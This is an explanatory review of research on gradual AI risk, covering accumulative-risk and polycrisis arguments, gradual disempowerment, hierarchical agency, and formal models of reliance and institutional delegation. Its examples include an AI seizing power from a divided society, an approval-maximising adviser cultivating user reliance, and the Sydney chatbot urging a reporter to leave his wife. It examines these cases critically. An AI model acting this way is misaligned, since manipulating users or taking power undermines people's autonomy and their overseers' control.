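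She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. In the economy, people who can afford to adapt to AI gain most from it, which widens inequality. In politics, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, until democratic institutions weaken. These processes also affect each other, since rich companies can influence governments and military rivalry directs public money towards AI.

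The paper has no equations, but an invented example shows what must be true for the hypothesis to hold. In it, a society can repair 10 units of damage a year, and each unit left unrepaired lowers the next year's repair capacity by half a unit. A cyberattack then leaves 6 units of unrepaired damage.

| Everyday harm from AI each year | Unrepaired damage just after the attack | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
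|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 units | 6 | 7 | 8.5 | 10.75 |

Before the attack, both societies repair all their damage each year, so they look equally healthy. Afterwards, the society with 4 units of everyday harm recovers within two years, while the one with 8 never catches up. The first can recover from any shock smaller than 12 units, but the second can recover only from shocks smaller than 4.

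The result depends on the rule that damage reduces the capacity for repair. If capacity stayed at 10, both societies would recover, though the second would take longer. The accumulative hypothesis therefore requires evidence that harms from AI damage the institutions that would otherwise correct them, not just a long list of harms.

The threshold is also hard to locate. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers could estimate it from past cases, expert opinion, risk assessments and continuous monitoring, but she leaves that work to others. She considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and replies that the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know how close it is to the threshold now.

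### From first harm to collapse in the MISTER scenario

To make the hypothesis concrete, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. AI assistants help people with most decisions, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. She calls the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after the harms that have built up by then:

- **Manipulation.** AI produces propaganda tailored to each person and adjusts it as people respond. Someone it has fooled once becomes easier to fool again, and reasonable public debate becomes nearly impossible.
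- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a message from a friend is real.
- **Surveillance and erosion of trust.** Democracies monitor their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people change their behaviour because someone might be watching.
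- **Economic destabilisation.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes that a proper basic income would need, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
- **Rights infringement.** Constant data collection has ended most privacy, and automated profiling treats some groups unfairly.

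None of these would destroy civilisation on its own. In the scenario, the collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and each later step depends on further assumptions.

| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The attack causes blackouts across whole continents | The grids share weaknesses, and defenders with AI of their own can't protect or quickly restart them |
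| Financial markets and national economies crash | Markets are already fragile, and suspending trade doesn't contain the damage |
| Riots spread, and distrust hinders relief work | People who have stopped believing the news also stop cooperating with neighbours and emergency services |
| AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail | These services rely on AI and can't return to manual work |
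| Governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts become larger wars | States in crisis attack one another, when they might instead seek help or concentrate on problems at home |
| Civilisation collapses for good | No region keeps enough people, knowledge and equipment to rebuild |

A scenario with this many steps is unlikely to happen exactly as written. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have about a 26% chance of happening. At 50% per step, the chance would be under 2%. This counts against the scenario more than against the accumulative hypothesis, because a weakened society could collapse in many other ways. Kasirzadeh offers MISTER as an illustration and gives no probability for either hypothesis, saying only that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative one less plausible.

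The last step has the least support. One objection discussed in the paper is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But COVID-19 mainly shows how fast a crisis can spread. Most of what it disrupted later recovered, so it is weak evidence that a worldwide crisis would be permanent.

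Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a stronger argument would have to show why attempts to intervene fail, and why people living in very different places and conditions could neither adapt nor rebuild. MISTER covers the failure to intervene in some detail but contains little about rebuilding. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harm causes a catastrophe that isn't existential, and her evidence fits that version better.

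### The quarrel between AI ethics and existential-risk research

Kasirzadeh also wants to settle a dispute between AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and existential risk researchers, who mostly study the possible loss of control over very capable systems. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CNN that his worries differed from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts that a month after Hinton announced he was leaving Google, Gebru questioned how much serious attention existential worries deserve.

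Kasirzadeh attributes the split to several causes. Existential-risk researchers long based their thinking on single agents acting in an environment, while ethics researchers studied many other kinds of AI. Some leading writers on existential risk also held views that many ethics researchers found irrelevant or objectionable, such as effective altruism or longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

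If ordinary harms can build up to an existential catastrophe, researchers who study social risks and those who study existential risks are studying parts of the same process. Kasirzadeh concludes that it is a mistake to treat the two kinds of risk as entirely separate. She also thinks the separation affects regulation. One set of rules covers discrimination and another covers extreme dangers, so nobody may notice a risk that builds up across both.

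She proposes combining two kinds of oversight. For decisive risks, she recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI and plans for a rapid emergency response. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses across the banking system. She also wants safety researchers to give the build-up of social harms as much attention as the failures of superintelligence.

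Other writers have used Kasirzadeh's distinction to bring neglected subjects into AI safety. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to jobs, arguing that falling shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could increase polarisation and eventually lead to catastrophe. The term "accumulative risk" has also become looser. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses it for risks that come from people's repeated use of AI and argues that these deserve attention alongside existential risk, whereas Kasirzadeh treats accumulative risk as a type of existential risk.

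Kasirzadeh's proposal resolves only part of the dispute, because the two groups would still rank harms differently. If a faulty AI system wrongly stopped benefit payments to a few thousand families, an ethics researcher could call this urgent because of the harm to those families. Someone who ranks harms by how much they weaken civilisation might give it low priority. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, so she can't justify all of AI ethics on existential grounds, though AI ethics doesn't need that justification.

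### Is accumulated harm a distinct kind of risk?

Both of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses end in an existential catastrophe, so her two "types" of risk are types of cause. A critic could accept everything she says about weakened societies and still count only the final attack or war as the existential risk. The earlier harms would then be risk factors, as high blood pressure is for a stroke. Two researchers had already described present and near-term AI as a potential existential risk factor in 2022.

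Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, gives this interpretation some support in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), which he presents as complementary to Kasirzadeh's work. A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. Bales argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another much worse, and that the total could be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. He considers this plausible enough to investigate, as NASA investigates possible failures before a mission, but doesn't claim that it is likely.

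He also explains in more detail than Kasirzadeh how one harm could make others worse. In each case, AI reduces a society's general ability to deal with problems:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest. Ambitious people who can't join the elite try to overthrow it, with support from those who have lost out.
- Constant emergencies use up money, staff and attention. COVID-19 left Britain's health service with little spare capacity at its peaks, and a long series of disasters could also make people give up.
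- Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to do so.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong and what to do about it.

Through processes like these, damage would reduce a society's capacity for repair. Bales cites historical and economic research for some of them, so this part of the case depends less on an imagined future than MISTER does. He admits leaving out effects in the other direction, such as a dramatic AI accident that might lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms.

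Bales then describes three ways a polycrisis could end. A small group could gain extreme power, people could hand control of society to competing AI systems, or an AI could seize power. The last is the decisive catastrophe that Kasirzadeh contrasts with accumulation, but accumulation and takeover can be parts of the same catastrophe. Ordinary harms make a takeover easier, because a divided society is worse at noticing and stopping an AI that seeks power. Concentrated power is also easier to seize. Bales mentions the theory that this is why Spain conquered parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was spread more widely.

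The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, argues for keeping the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, she responds to three philosophers who examined how humanity might survive powerful AI. In one of their scenarios, technical limits stop AI from becoming dangerously capable. Vredenburgh replies that accumulative risk would remain, because organisations could still weaken society by using less advanced AI everywhere.

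A serious accident might also persuade people to ban powerful AI. She thinks this is less likely to work against some accumulative risks, because a weakening system may show no sign of trouble until it reaches its threshold. Her example is banking. In the decades before a financial crisis, deregulation allowed banks to hold less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules. Since the crisis, central banks have used stress tests, which calculate whether a bank would survive a sudden shock. She would like researchers to develop similar tests for how vulnerable societies are to AI.

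Vredenburgh also shows that decisive risk, like accumulative risk, can build up gradually. Each decision to develop a slightly more advanced AI might add very little to the chance of a sudden takeover, while thousands of such decisions add a great deal. This causes trouble for the precautionary principle, which rules out choices that carry a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess each new AI system separately or all of them together. It would permit a single system, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits may be large, but it might forbid all such systems taken together.

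The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk is useful for choosing policies, even if accumulated harm is only a slower cause of familiar disasters. Someone worried about a particular attack can try to prevent it, but preventing one shock achieves little if a society is so weak that many others could ruin it. That society needs to become more resilient.

### Collapse compared with disempowerment

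Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both describe gradual processes that spread between the economy, politics and other systems, but Kasirzadeh expects them to end in irreversible collapse, while Kulveit's team expects permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki also list these as separate outcomes, alongside human extinction.

| | Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) |
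|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Harms such as cyberattacks and disinformation | Useful tasks and decisions that people hand to AI |
| What people lose | The ability to recover from shocks | The influence they had because others needed them |
| Final trigger | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Condition of the economy | Unstable, then ruined | Possibly booming |
| Condition of the AI systems | Many fail | They may work very well |

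Economic collapse and disempowerment partly exclude each other, because disempowerment can only last if the AI systems keep working. A blackout long enough to destroy an economy would also shut down the data centres that AI runs on. Survivors would need one another's work again, so they would regain some of the influence they had lost, though in a much poorer world. A society could still face both dangers at different times, for instance if it became dependent on AI and then lost it.

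The remedies for accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment overlap more than the outcomes do. A hospital that keeps enough trained staff to work without AI can keep running if its systems fail, and it also still needs people. Monitoring is harder to reconcile with both aims, because governments that used AI to watch every sector for growing risks, as a large version of Kasirzadeh's network might require, could become more resilient while handing more of their judgement to AI.

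### Krook on a benevolent AI

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that acts in humanity's best interests and gives everyone excellent advice. Nothing collapses, but Krook argues that this would still be an existential catastrophe because people would lose their autonomy, their capacity to decide the course of their own lives.

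He relies on four assumptions:

1. People have autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing it.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves only gives them worse results.
4. Institutions will come to prefer the AGI's decisions and resist human ones.

His main comparison is with conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't look after their own interests. All of humanity would have such a guardian. People could still insist on choosing for themselves, but they would do better by obeying. As their skills decayed from lack of practice, the guardian would become harder to dismiss.

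Krook defends the first assumption with the "happy slave" argument. American slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were content, as if food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that enslaved people sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass showed that observers had mistaken misery for contentment, but this doesn't prove that everyone who gives up decisions is unhappy. Slaveholders also used force, whereas someone who follows an assistant's advice can normally ignore it. The comparison is closer if the fourth assumption holds. For example, if banks refused loans to people who overruled their AI advisers, anyone who needed a loan would have little real choice but to follow the advice.

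The benevolent AGI is also in tension with the first assumption. If losing autonomy is a harm that nothing can outweigh, an AGI that served people's interests would avoid causing it. It could refuse to choose anyone's spouse or career, or help people practise making decisions. Krook's argument works better if the AGI serves a narrower idea of welfare, such as health and income, or if competition between institutions pushes people aside whatever the AGI recommends. The second version is close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

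Krook says his account differs from theirs because the catastrophe he describes isn't an alignment problem. This makes his case a useful test of how much control people can lose without losing welfare. Someone who values autonomy only as a means to a good life may see no catastrophe in it.

### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts like these leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he focuses on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit's team. He credits both with bringing politics, economics and culture into a debate that was mostly about machines.

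Jedlička mainly criticises both papers for remaining close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. He says the feedback they describe always makes matters worse and never slows the process down. He also finds little conflict or organised action in either account, so people watch the catastrophe approach. He blames this partly on the papers' choice of theory, which treats society as a set of interacting systems. Sociologists have long criticised this approach for neglecting conflict and people's ability to act. Jedlička proposes five groups of social mechanisms that could change the course of events.

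| Mechanism | Example | Possible effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Customers believe that a sound bank is failing, withdraw their money, and cause it to fail | People act on what they believe about AI before its effects are clear |
| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers took action over AI in 2023 | People who lose from AI organise against it, and those who depend on it for their living defend it |
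| Path dependence and lock-in | An 1846 law settled a dispute over the width of Britain's railway tracks | Early choices, such as whether companies publish their models, become hard to reverse |
| Differences between political systems | The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently | AI spreads at different speeds, with different results |
| Attachment and reactance | Children bonded with robots within days in one study, while people who feel that they are losing a freedom often fight to restore it | Some people become loyal to AI, and others rebel |

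Jedlička expects these mechanisms to lead to different outcomes as they interact. One country might protect workers and avoid serious conflict, while another might divide into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence. The result could be new laws, violence, or the disempowerment that Kulveit's team predict.

The charge about feedback is partly fair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path does include a zigzag to show local recoveries, and she asks how to recognise when stabilising feedback can no longer contain the damage. But she discusses corrections only briefly, and none succeeds in MISTER, where citizens' resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance.

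This matters greatly to her conclusion. In the earlier invented example, unrepaired damage lowered a society's capacity for repair, and the society with 8 units of everyday harm never recovered from the attack. Suppose instead that damage alarms people into action, so that each unrepaired unit raises capacity by half a unit. The same society then has 1 unit of damage left after a year and none after two. Jedlička gives reasons to expect this kind of response, and Bales gives reasons to expect the opposite. Both responses probably happen, and neither author measures which is stronger.

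The complaint that there is too little conflict applies better to Kulveit's team than to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes riots and wars. She leaves out conflict that changes how people use AI before the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and revolts, but they argue that these will lose force once states and companies no longer need people. Jedlička acknowledges that they expect AI-assisted security forces to prevent a revolution, but he doesn't say in detail why they are wrong.

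Jedlička's historical examples are inconclusive. The Luddites failed to stop the power loom, and he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had more leverage because studios still needed their scripts. This suggests that resistance works best while the people resisting are still necessary, as Kulveit's team would also predict. His point about political systems is also incomplete. A bloc that adopts AI slowly may keep its people influential for a time, but he says little about how it would withstand richer or better-armed rivals that adopt it quickly.

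Jedlička's most original idea avoids some of these difficulties because it concerns what people do early on. He defines a social singularity as a break in social life that happens because people expect a technological singularity, the point at which AI advances beyond human control or understanding, perhaps by improving itself. The reaction must be strong enough to redirect how companies and governments develop, use or control AI, so protest or delayed regulation alone is not enough. It might prevent the technological singularity altogether, which would make the prediction self-defeating. It might also fail, and a failed uprising could strengthen those already in power.

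People who react to a forecast can act while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument about lost leverage would not yet apply. Their own warning could contribute to such a reaction. This is a better reply to their argument than the example of the Luddites, although it depends on enough people believing the forecast in time.

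The idea is harder to use as a prediction. Jedlička gives no measure of how strong a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, and he says his framework isn't a complete predictive model. He also allows that events could follow the gradual-disempowerment account for years before unrest suddenly interrupted them. A long period without serious resistance would therefore fit both his view and the one he criticises.

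## Formal models of how people lose influence over larger systems

Jedlička and Bales disagree about whether harm from AI would make a society less able to repair itself or alarm it into action. In a formal model, the author has to specify which quantities affect which others, so readers can check whether the conclusion follows, though settling the disagreement would also require data. ACS, the Prague group, has been looking for a general model since 2022. In 2026, two researchers outside the group published narrower models.

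### Several boundaries at once

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) builds its theory on its founding claim that alignment problems at different boundaries, such as those between developer and AI, developer and state, or state and citizens, affect one another. Its example is "truthful AI", a proposal for AI systems that do not lie. A developer would have to train its models to be truthful, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a lie. If a government decided this, it would gain power over both developers and citizens.

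Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, called the boundary between developers and a single AI by far the hardest. He argued that the skills needed to keep a laboratory's secrets or persuade a government have almost nothing in common with those needed to build a very intelligent machine that doesn't kill everyone. He suspected that people were turning to politics because it looked less unsolvable, then drawing a neat diagram to connect it to the technical problem.

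The group replied that Yudkowsky imagines a sharp line between AI too weak to help with alignment and AI strong enough to kill everyone. The group expects capabilities to grow mostly smoothly. In that case, the most powerful AI would remain weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would resist a takeover. Companies and states would also have moved much of their thinking to AI before anyone built a system capable of a takeover, so AI would already have changed the political world in which developers worked. The group also replied that researchers "do not really know" what the goal of alignment is, because the people an AI should serve are in conflict with themselves and each other.

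One participant objected that the group was using "continuity" to cover several separate claims. Progress could be slow, for example, without any AI being both safe and capable enough to help much with alignment. The group conceded it would be far more pessimistic about its own work if it expected sudden jumps. Its answer therefore depends on gradual progress and doesn't show that Yudkowsky's problem is solvable.

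### Agents made of other agents

The group tries to describe several levels together in its work on hierarchical agency. It calls a composite agent, such as a company, a superagent and its parts subagents. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a post written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit says he has no satisfactory rule for telling a superagent from a collection of agents. As a working test, he follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating something as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. A corporation usually passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't.

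A superagent can be weaker than its members. Kulveit gives the example of a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has only a little agency of its own. A group and its members also influence each other. A cult can become more capable as its followers become less able to act for themselves, and a team can compete with the company it belongs to for an employee's loyalty.

Gradual disempowerment would be the same process on the largest scale, with a state or an economy becoming better at pursuing its own goals while the people in it lost the ability to pursue theirs. The group had already suggested in 2022 that today's powerful superagents might persist but gradually come to run on machines instead of people.

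Several existing theories describe part of the relation between superagents and subagents.

| Theory | What it describes | What the group finds missing |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Choices by agents at the same level, whose results depend on one another | The relation between an agent and the larger agent it belongs to |
| Social choice theory | How individual preferences combine into a collective one | How the collective changes the individuals |
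| Market models | How traders move prices and prices guide traders | Most dealings other than trade |
| Cartesian frames, by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant | What an agent can do in its environment | A good way to represent beliefs and goals |

Kulveit has three requirements for a better theory. First, it should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so that a company and an employee are both agents. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent and can't form part of a larger agent. Second, the theory should represent intentions. Third, it should be rich enough to describe real conflicts between levels. He hopes it would eventually let researchers define precisely what it means for a superagent to be kind to its parts.

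A commenter on the 2022 announcement pointed out that organisational economists already use game theory to study firms and their employees, managers and contractors. This is a fair objection to the claim that game theory covers only equals. In a typical model, an owner designs a contract that gives a worker reasons to do what the owner wants. But the owner's aims are fixed. The model doesn't explain how a firm's aims emerge from the people in it, or how working there changes what those people want.

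Another commenter doubted that mathematics was the right tool, since people who study politics or psychology combine many partial theories rather than relying on one formalism. Kulveit answered that a mathematical account of how values should change would hold up better as AI systems become more intelligent. That would be valuable, but it isn't evidence that such a theory is possible.

### A principal with conflicting parts

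The group's most developed model concerns the principal, H, which is the person or organisation that an AI should serve. H has parts p₁ to pₙ, which have different goals but the same beliefs about the world. An aggregation rule, Σ, turns these goals into actions. An alignment function, f(H), maps the whole principal to an AI, A.

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) ask what it would mean for a system A to do "what H wants" when H is made up of parts. It could mean doing whatever Σ, the aggregation of those parts, produces, or doing what the individual parts want. It could also mean following a Pareto-optimal rule, whose choices can't be changed to help one part without hurting another.

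An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A woman asks an AI which job to take, and each job gets a score out of 10 for each of three of her motives.

| Part of the principal | Job abroad | Present job | New local job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wish for financial security | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Attachment to family | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 24 |

Suppose a woman is choosing between a job abroad, a local job and staying where she is, and her three motives rank these options differently. An AI that follows the majority of her motives recommends the job abroad, which two of the three rank first. An AI that follows only her attachment to family tells her to stay where she is. An AI that seeks the compromise with the highest total score across her motives recommends the local job. All three AIs could claim to be doing what she wants.

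Pareto optimality can't be used to choose between these options, because switching from any one to another makes at least one motive worse off. The compromise also depends on how strong each motive's preferences are. If the AI knew only the rankings and gave two points for each first place and one for each second, the job abroad would win and the local job would come last.

The same arithmetic applies if the parts are three ministries or three groups of citizens, so it is relevant to the dispute between Davidson and Kulveit over whom an AI in government would serve. An AI might count as aligned with the state whether it followed official decisions, obeyed the president or looked for a compromise among citizens.

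The AI may also change its principal. *The self-unalignment problem* gives the example of an assistant that is asked to make someone more productive at work and could do so by making them care less about friends, family, sports and art. Serving the principal's parts directly can also go wrong. An AI asked to book a couple's holiday might conclude that the user, after enough reflection, would want to leave their partner, and choose a horrible destination to cause the break-up.

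One possible solution is for the parts to bargain, with an AI finding a Pareto-optimal plan. However, Andrew Critch proved that when the parts hold different beliefs, such a plan increasingly favours whichever part predicts events best. Suppose two parts start with equal weight, and one gives each event that happens an 80% chance while the other gives it 40%. The better predictor has twice the other's weight after one event and 32 times its weight after five. Kulveit and Hadshar call this result "somewhat cruel", because a part could lose its say merely by being a poor forecaster. They add that a part with simple values would have an advantage, since it could devote more of its limited thinking to prediction.

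A commenter suggested avoiding the problem by building AI that follows instructions and does no damage. Another replied that people disagree about whether, for instance, cosmetic surgery or replacing a human body with artificial parts counts as damage. Someone would still have to combine those conflicting views.

Kulveit and Hadshar apply their model to the conversation in which Sydney, the unstable Bing Chat personality, urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but he also seemed to want a shocking story, which the conversation gave him. They conclude that almost any behaviour can count as aligned if nobody has specified how the AI should handle its principal's internal conflicts. Their model exposes this gap but gives no reason to prefer one alignment function over another.

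### What the group has completed

In the 2022 announcement, the group promised longer accounts of its ideas within months. Two years later, Kulveit wrote that several attempts to introduce the concept of hierarchical agency had never got beyond drafts, so he tried explaining it to Claude.

"Predictive Minds" (December 2023) approaches agency through active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Kulveit explains in Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or move the body to make it come true. Someone who predicts that she will soon be holding a cup of tea can correct the error by picking up the cup. The theory treats preferences as predictions that the brain can't revise, such as the prediction of a normal body temperature.

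"Predictive Minds" compares this account with large language models, which learn by predicting text. Its main finding is that these models lack the fast loop between action and perception that living things have. A model's answers change the world when people publish or act on them, but the model doesn't promptly learn from the results. The paper then considers what would happen if that loop became tighter.

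Filan questioned whether perception and action can work the same way. A person who predicts seeing a cup could satisfy the prediction by looking at a picture of one instead of reaching for their tea. Kulveit said that neuroscientists broadly accept the account of perception but dispute its extension to action. He compared the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still working out which formulations were equivalent.

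He is interested in active inference as a basis for hierarchical agency because it expresses almost everything as beliefs. A model could then treat a company and an employee as the same kind of object, and the company could have a goal-like belief that its employees will be loyal. This would meet his first requirement, but nobody in the group has yet developed it into a complete theory.

The group also studies bounded rationality, or how agents act with limited information and computing power. Kulveit recommends "Free-Energy Equilibria", a paper on how such agents interact. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) credits the concept of a free-energy equilibrium to Hyland and colleagues and describes it as a joint policy in which every agent minimises its expected free energy. Free energy roughly measures how badly an agent's experience fits its predictions, including those that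 represent its preferences.

There may be many such equilibria, and in some of them a few agents control the others in ways that harm them. Disempowerment could therefore be stable even if everyone acted sensibly given their limits. But the definition concerns agents dealing with one another, so it doesn't explain how citizens make up a state or how that state acts on them.

In May 2026, Kulveit published the post "Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis". His profile that month still recommended the 2023 post, the 2024 dialogue and an essay by Richard Ngo to readers interested in mathematical theories of cooperation. No one has published the formalism the group set out to find. Kulveit wrote in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had a good one, and his dialogue ends with "To be continued".

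### An adviser that builds reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models one person and one AI that can only give advice. Like the other narrower models of 2026, it doesn't use a general theory of superagents. Adam Oberman works at McGill University, Mila and LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit in Montreal. He wanted to know whether someone who is always free to ignore an AI can still lose control to it.

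His everyday example is a driver who asks an assistant for a route. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking its directions. A year later she follows every turn it gives and couldn't find the way alone, although she still wants to go to the same places.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Reliance, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice | 0 at the start |
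| η | How strongly a message builds reliance | 0.1 for a message that cultivates reliance, 0 for a plain answer |
| δ | How fast reliance fades | 0 |
| α | How much extra approval a fully reliant user gives | 1 |
| c | Approval the AI gives up now by cultivating reliance | 0.1 |
| γ | The AI's patience, or how much it values approval one round later | Varies |

The main equation gives reliance in the next round:

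ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Some reliance fades, and the AI's message converts part of the person's remaining independence into reliance. In the example, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10 after one cultivating message and to 0.19 after two. The second message adds less because the person has only 90% of their independence left to convert.

The AI tries to maximise the approval it receives over time. A flattering or habit-forming message is slightly less useful than the best answer, so it lowers approval by 0.1 now. But the first such message raises approval by 0.1 in every later round, because people who rely on the AI question it less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.45, those later gains have a present value of 0.08, so the AI always gives the best answer. At γ = 0.55, their present value is 0.12, so it starts to encourage reliance.

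The general threshold is γ* = c ÷ (αη + c(1 − δ)), which is 0.5 with these numbers. At γ = 0.55 the AI sends two cultivating messages and stops, because a third would slightly reduce its total reward. A more patient AI continues for longer, stopping when reliance reaches about 89% at γ = 0.9 and about 99% at γ = 0.99. The same reward can therefore lead an AI to advise plainly in short relationships and manipulate in long ones.

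If reliance fades by itself, the AI can't push it to 100%. Constant cultivation brings it towards η ÷ (η + δ), where η is the rate at which cultivation builds reliance and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the limit is two-thirds.

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee herself whatever the AI recommends. In the example, she prefers a hard task worth 1 to an easy alternative worth 0, and the AI can steer her towards the easy one. At a reliance of 0.19, she can guarantee herself only 0.81 per round on average. If a benevolent AI always recommended the hard task, she would lose nothing in practice, but her guarantee would still be 0.81 because she couldn't fully resist if the AI changed its advice. This formalizes part of Krook's concern about benevolent AI, that people can lose control without losing welfare.

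Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases what the person can guarantee, provided that the AI can recommend anything she might have done anyway. His result about cultivating reliance depends mainly on assuming that the AI's messages change how much she relies on it. If reliance were fixed, the AI couldn't cultivate it. The AI would also have no reason to cultivate reliance if reliant users didn't give it more approval.

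Oberman chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from users. The theorem describes the best strategy for maximising approval, which a real AI may never learn. The person in the model either follows the advice or does what she would have done without it, whereas a real driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model also leaves out changes in what people want and the decay of their unaided skills.

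He presents the model as giving explicit dynamics to the core loop in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The model covers a single relationship between a person and an AI, in which the person loses control even though nobody forces her to use the AI. Kulveit and colleagues also rely on competition between firms and between states, which the equations do not include.

### Institutions that stop deciding

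*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models public institutions instead of individual users. Policy myopia is the habit of focusing on visible crises while neglecting slower, less visible dangers. Subramanyam Sahoo wrote the paper alone, as a fellow of a mentoring programme at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, and lists the University of Cambridge as his affiliation.

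Sahoo expects that AI systems that select information to capture attention will strengthen this habit. Institutions would move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and human deliberation would start to look too slow. Institutions would then hand more decisions to AI, lose the skills to question its recommendations, and hand over still more. Outdated values built into the AI would become hard to change because too few people could contest them.

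The formal model has three main variables. C is people's capacity to challenge and change the AI's recommendations. D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and S is how strongly AI amplifies attention-grabbing events. Capacity changes each year as follows:

C(next) = C × (1 − δD − α × U)

U is 1 if the institution leaves its capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss from complete delegation, at 8%, and α, the annual loss from disuse, at 9%. Oberman uses these symbols with different meanings. Delegation increases when S rises or C falls, but Sahoo gives no formula for how much. Sahoo includes no separate variable for outdated values.

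His main result is that capacity falls towards zero while delegation approaches 100%. He estimates that institutions would pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 with faster ones. All of these rates lead to the same endpoint, which he treats as evidence that the conclusion is robust.

But this endpoint follows almost directly from the equation, which has no term for increasing capacity. In the model, hiring, training and reform can at best avoid a loss. Capacity stays level only if institutions use it and delegate nothing, and otherwise it falls every year. Changing the rates alters how quickly it falls but can't show whether institutions could recover. Sahoo also claims that institutions with high initial capacity could limit delegation, but the equation allows this only if they reduce delegation to zero.

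Adding recovery to Sahoo's equation changes the result. In both versions, institutions delegate everything and leave their capacity unused from the first year, so they lose 17% of it annually. They rebuild nothing in the original equation, but with recovery added, training restores 5% of the missing capacity each year.

| Capacity left | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
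| No rebuilding | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% of missing capacity rebuilt each year | 29% | 23% | 23% |

Sahoo leaves recovery out, arguing that institutions wouldn't pay for it once AI could do the work more cheaply. That may be true after they have lost most of their capacity, but the equation applies the same assumption from the beginning, while they still have experts who could object.

The evidence for the rates is uneven. Some of it concerns organisations that outsourced work. Sahoo cites a study of British prisons as finding that the prison service lost about 8% of its internal capability per year after privatisation. This is a reasonable comparison, though private contractors aren't AI systems. He also cites an article as showing that complex cognitive skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice, though the article is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory".

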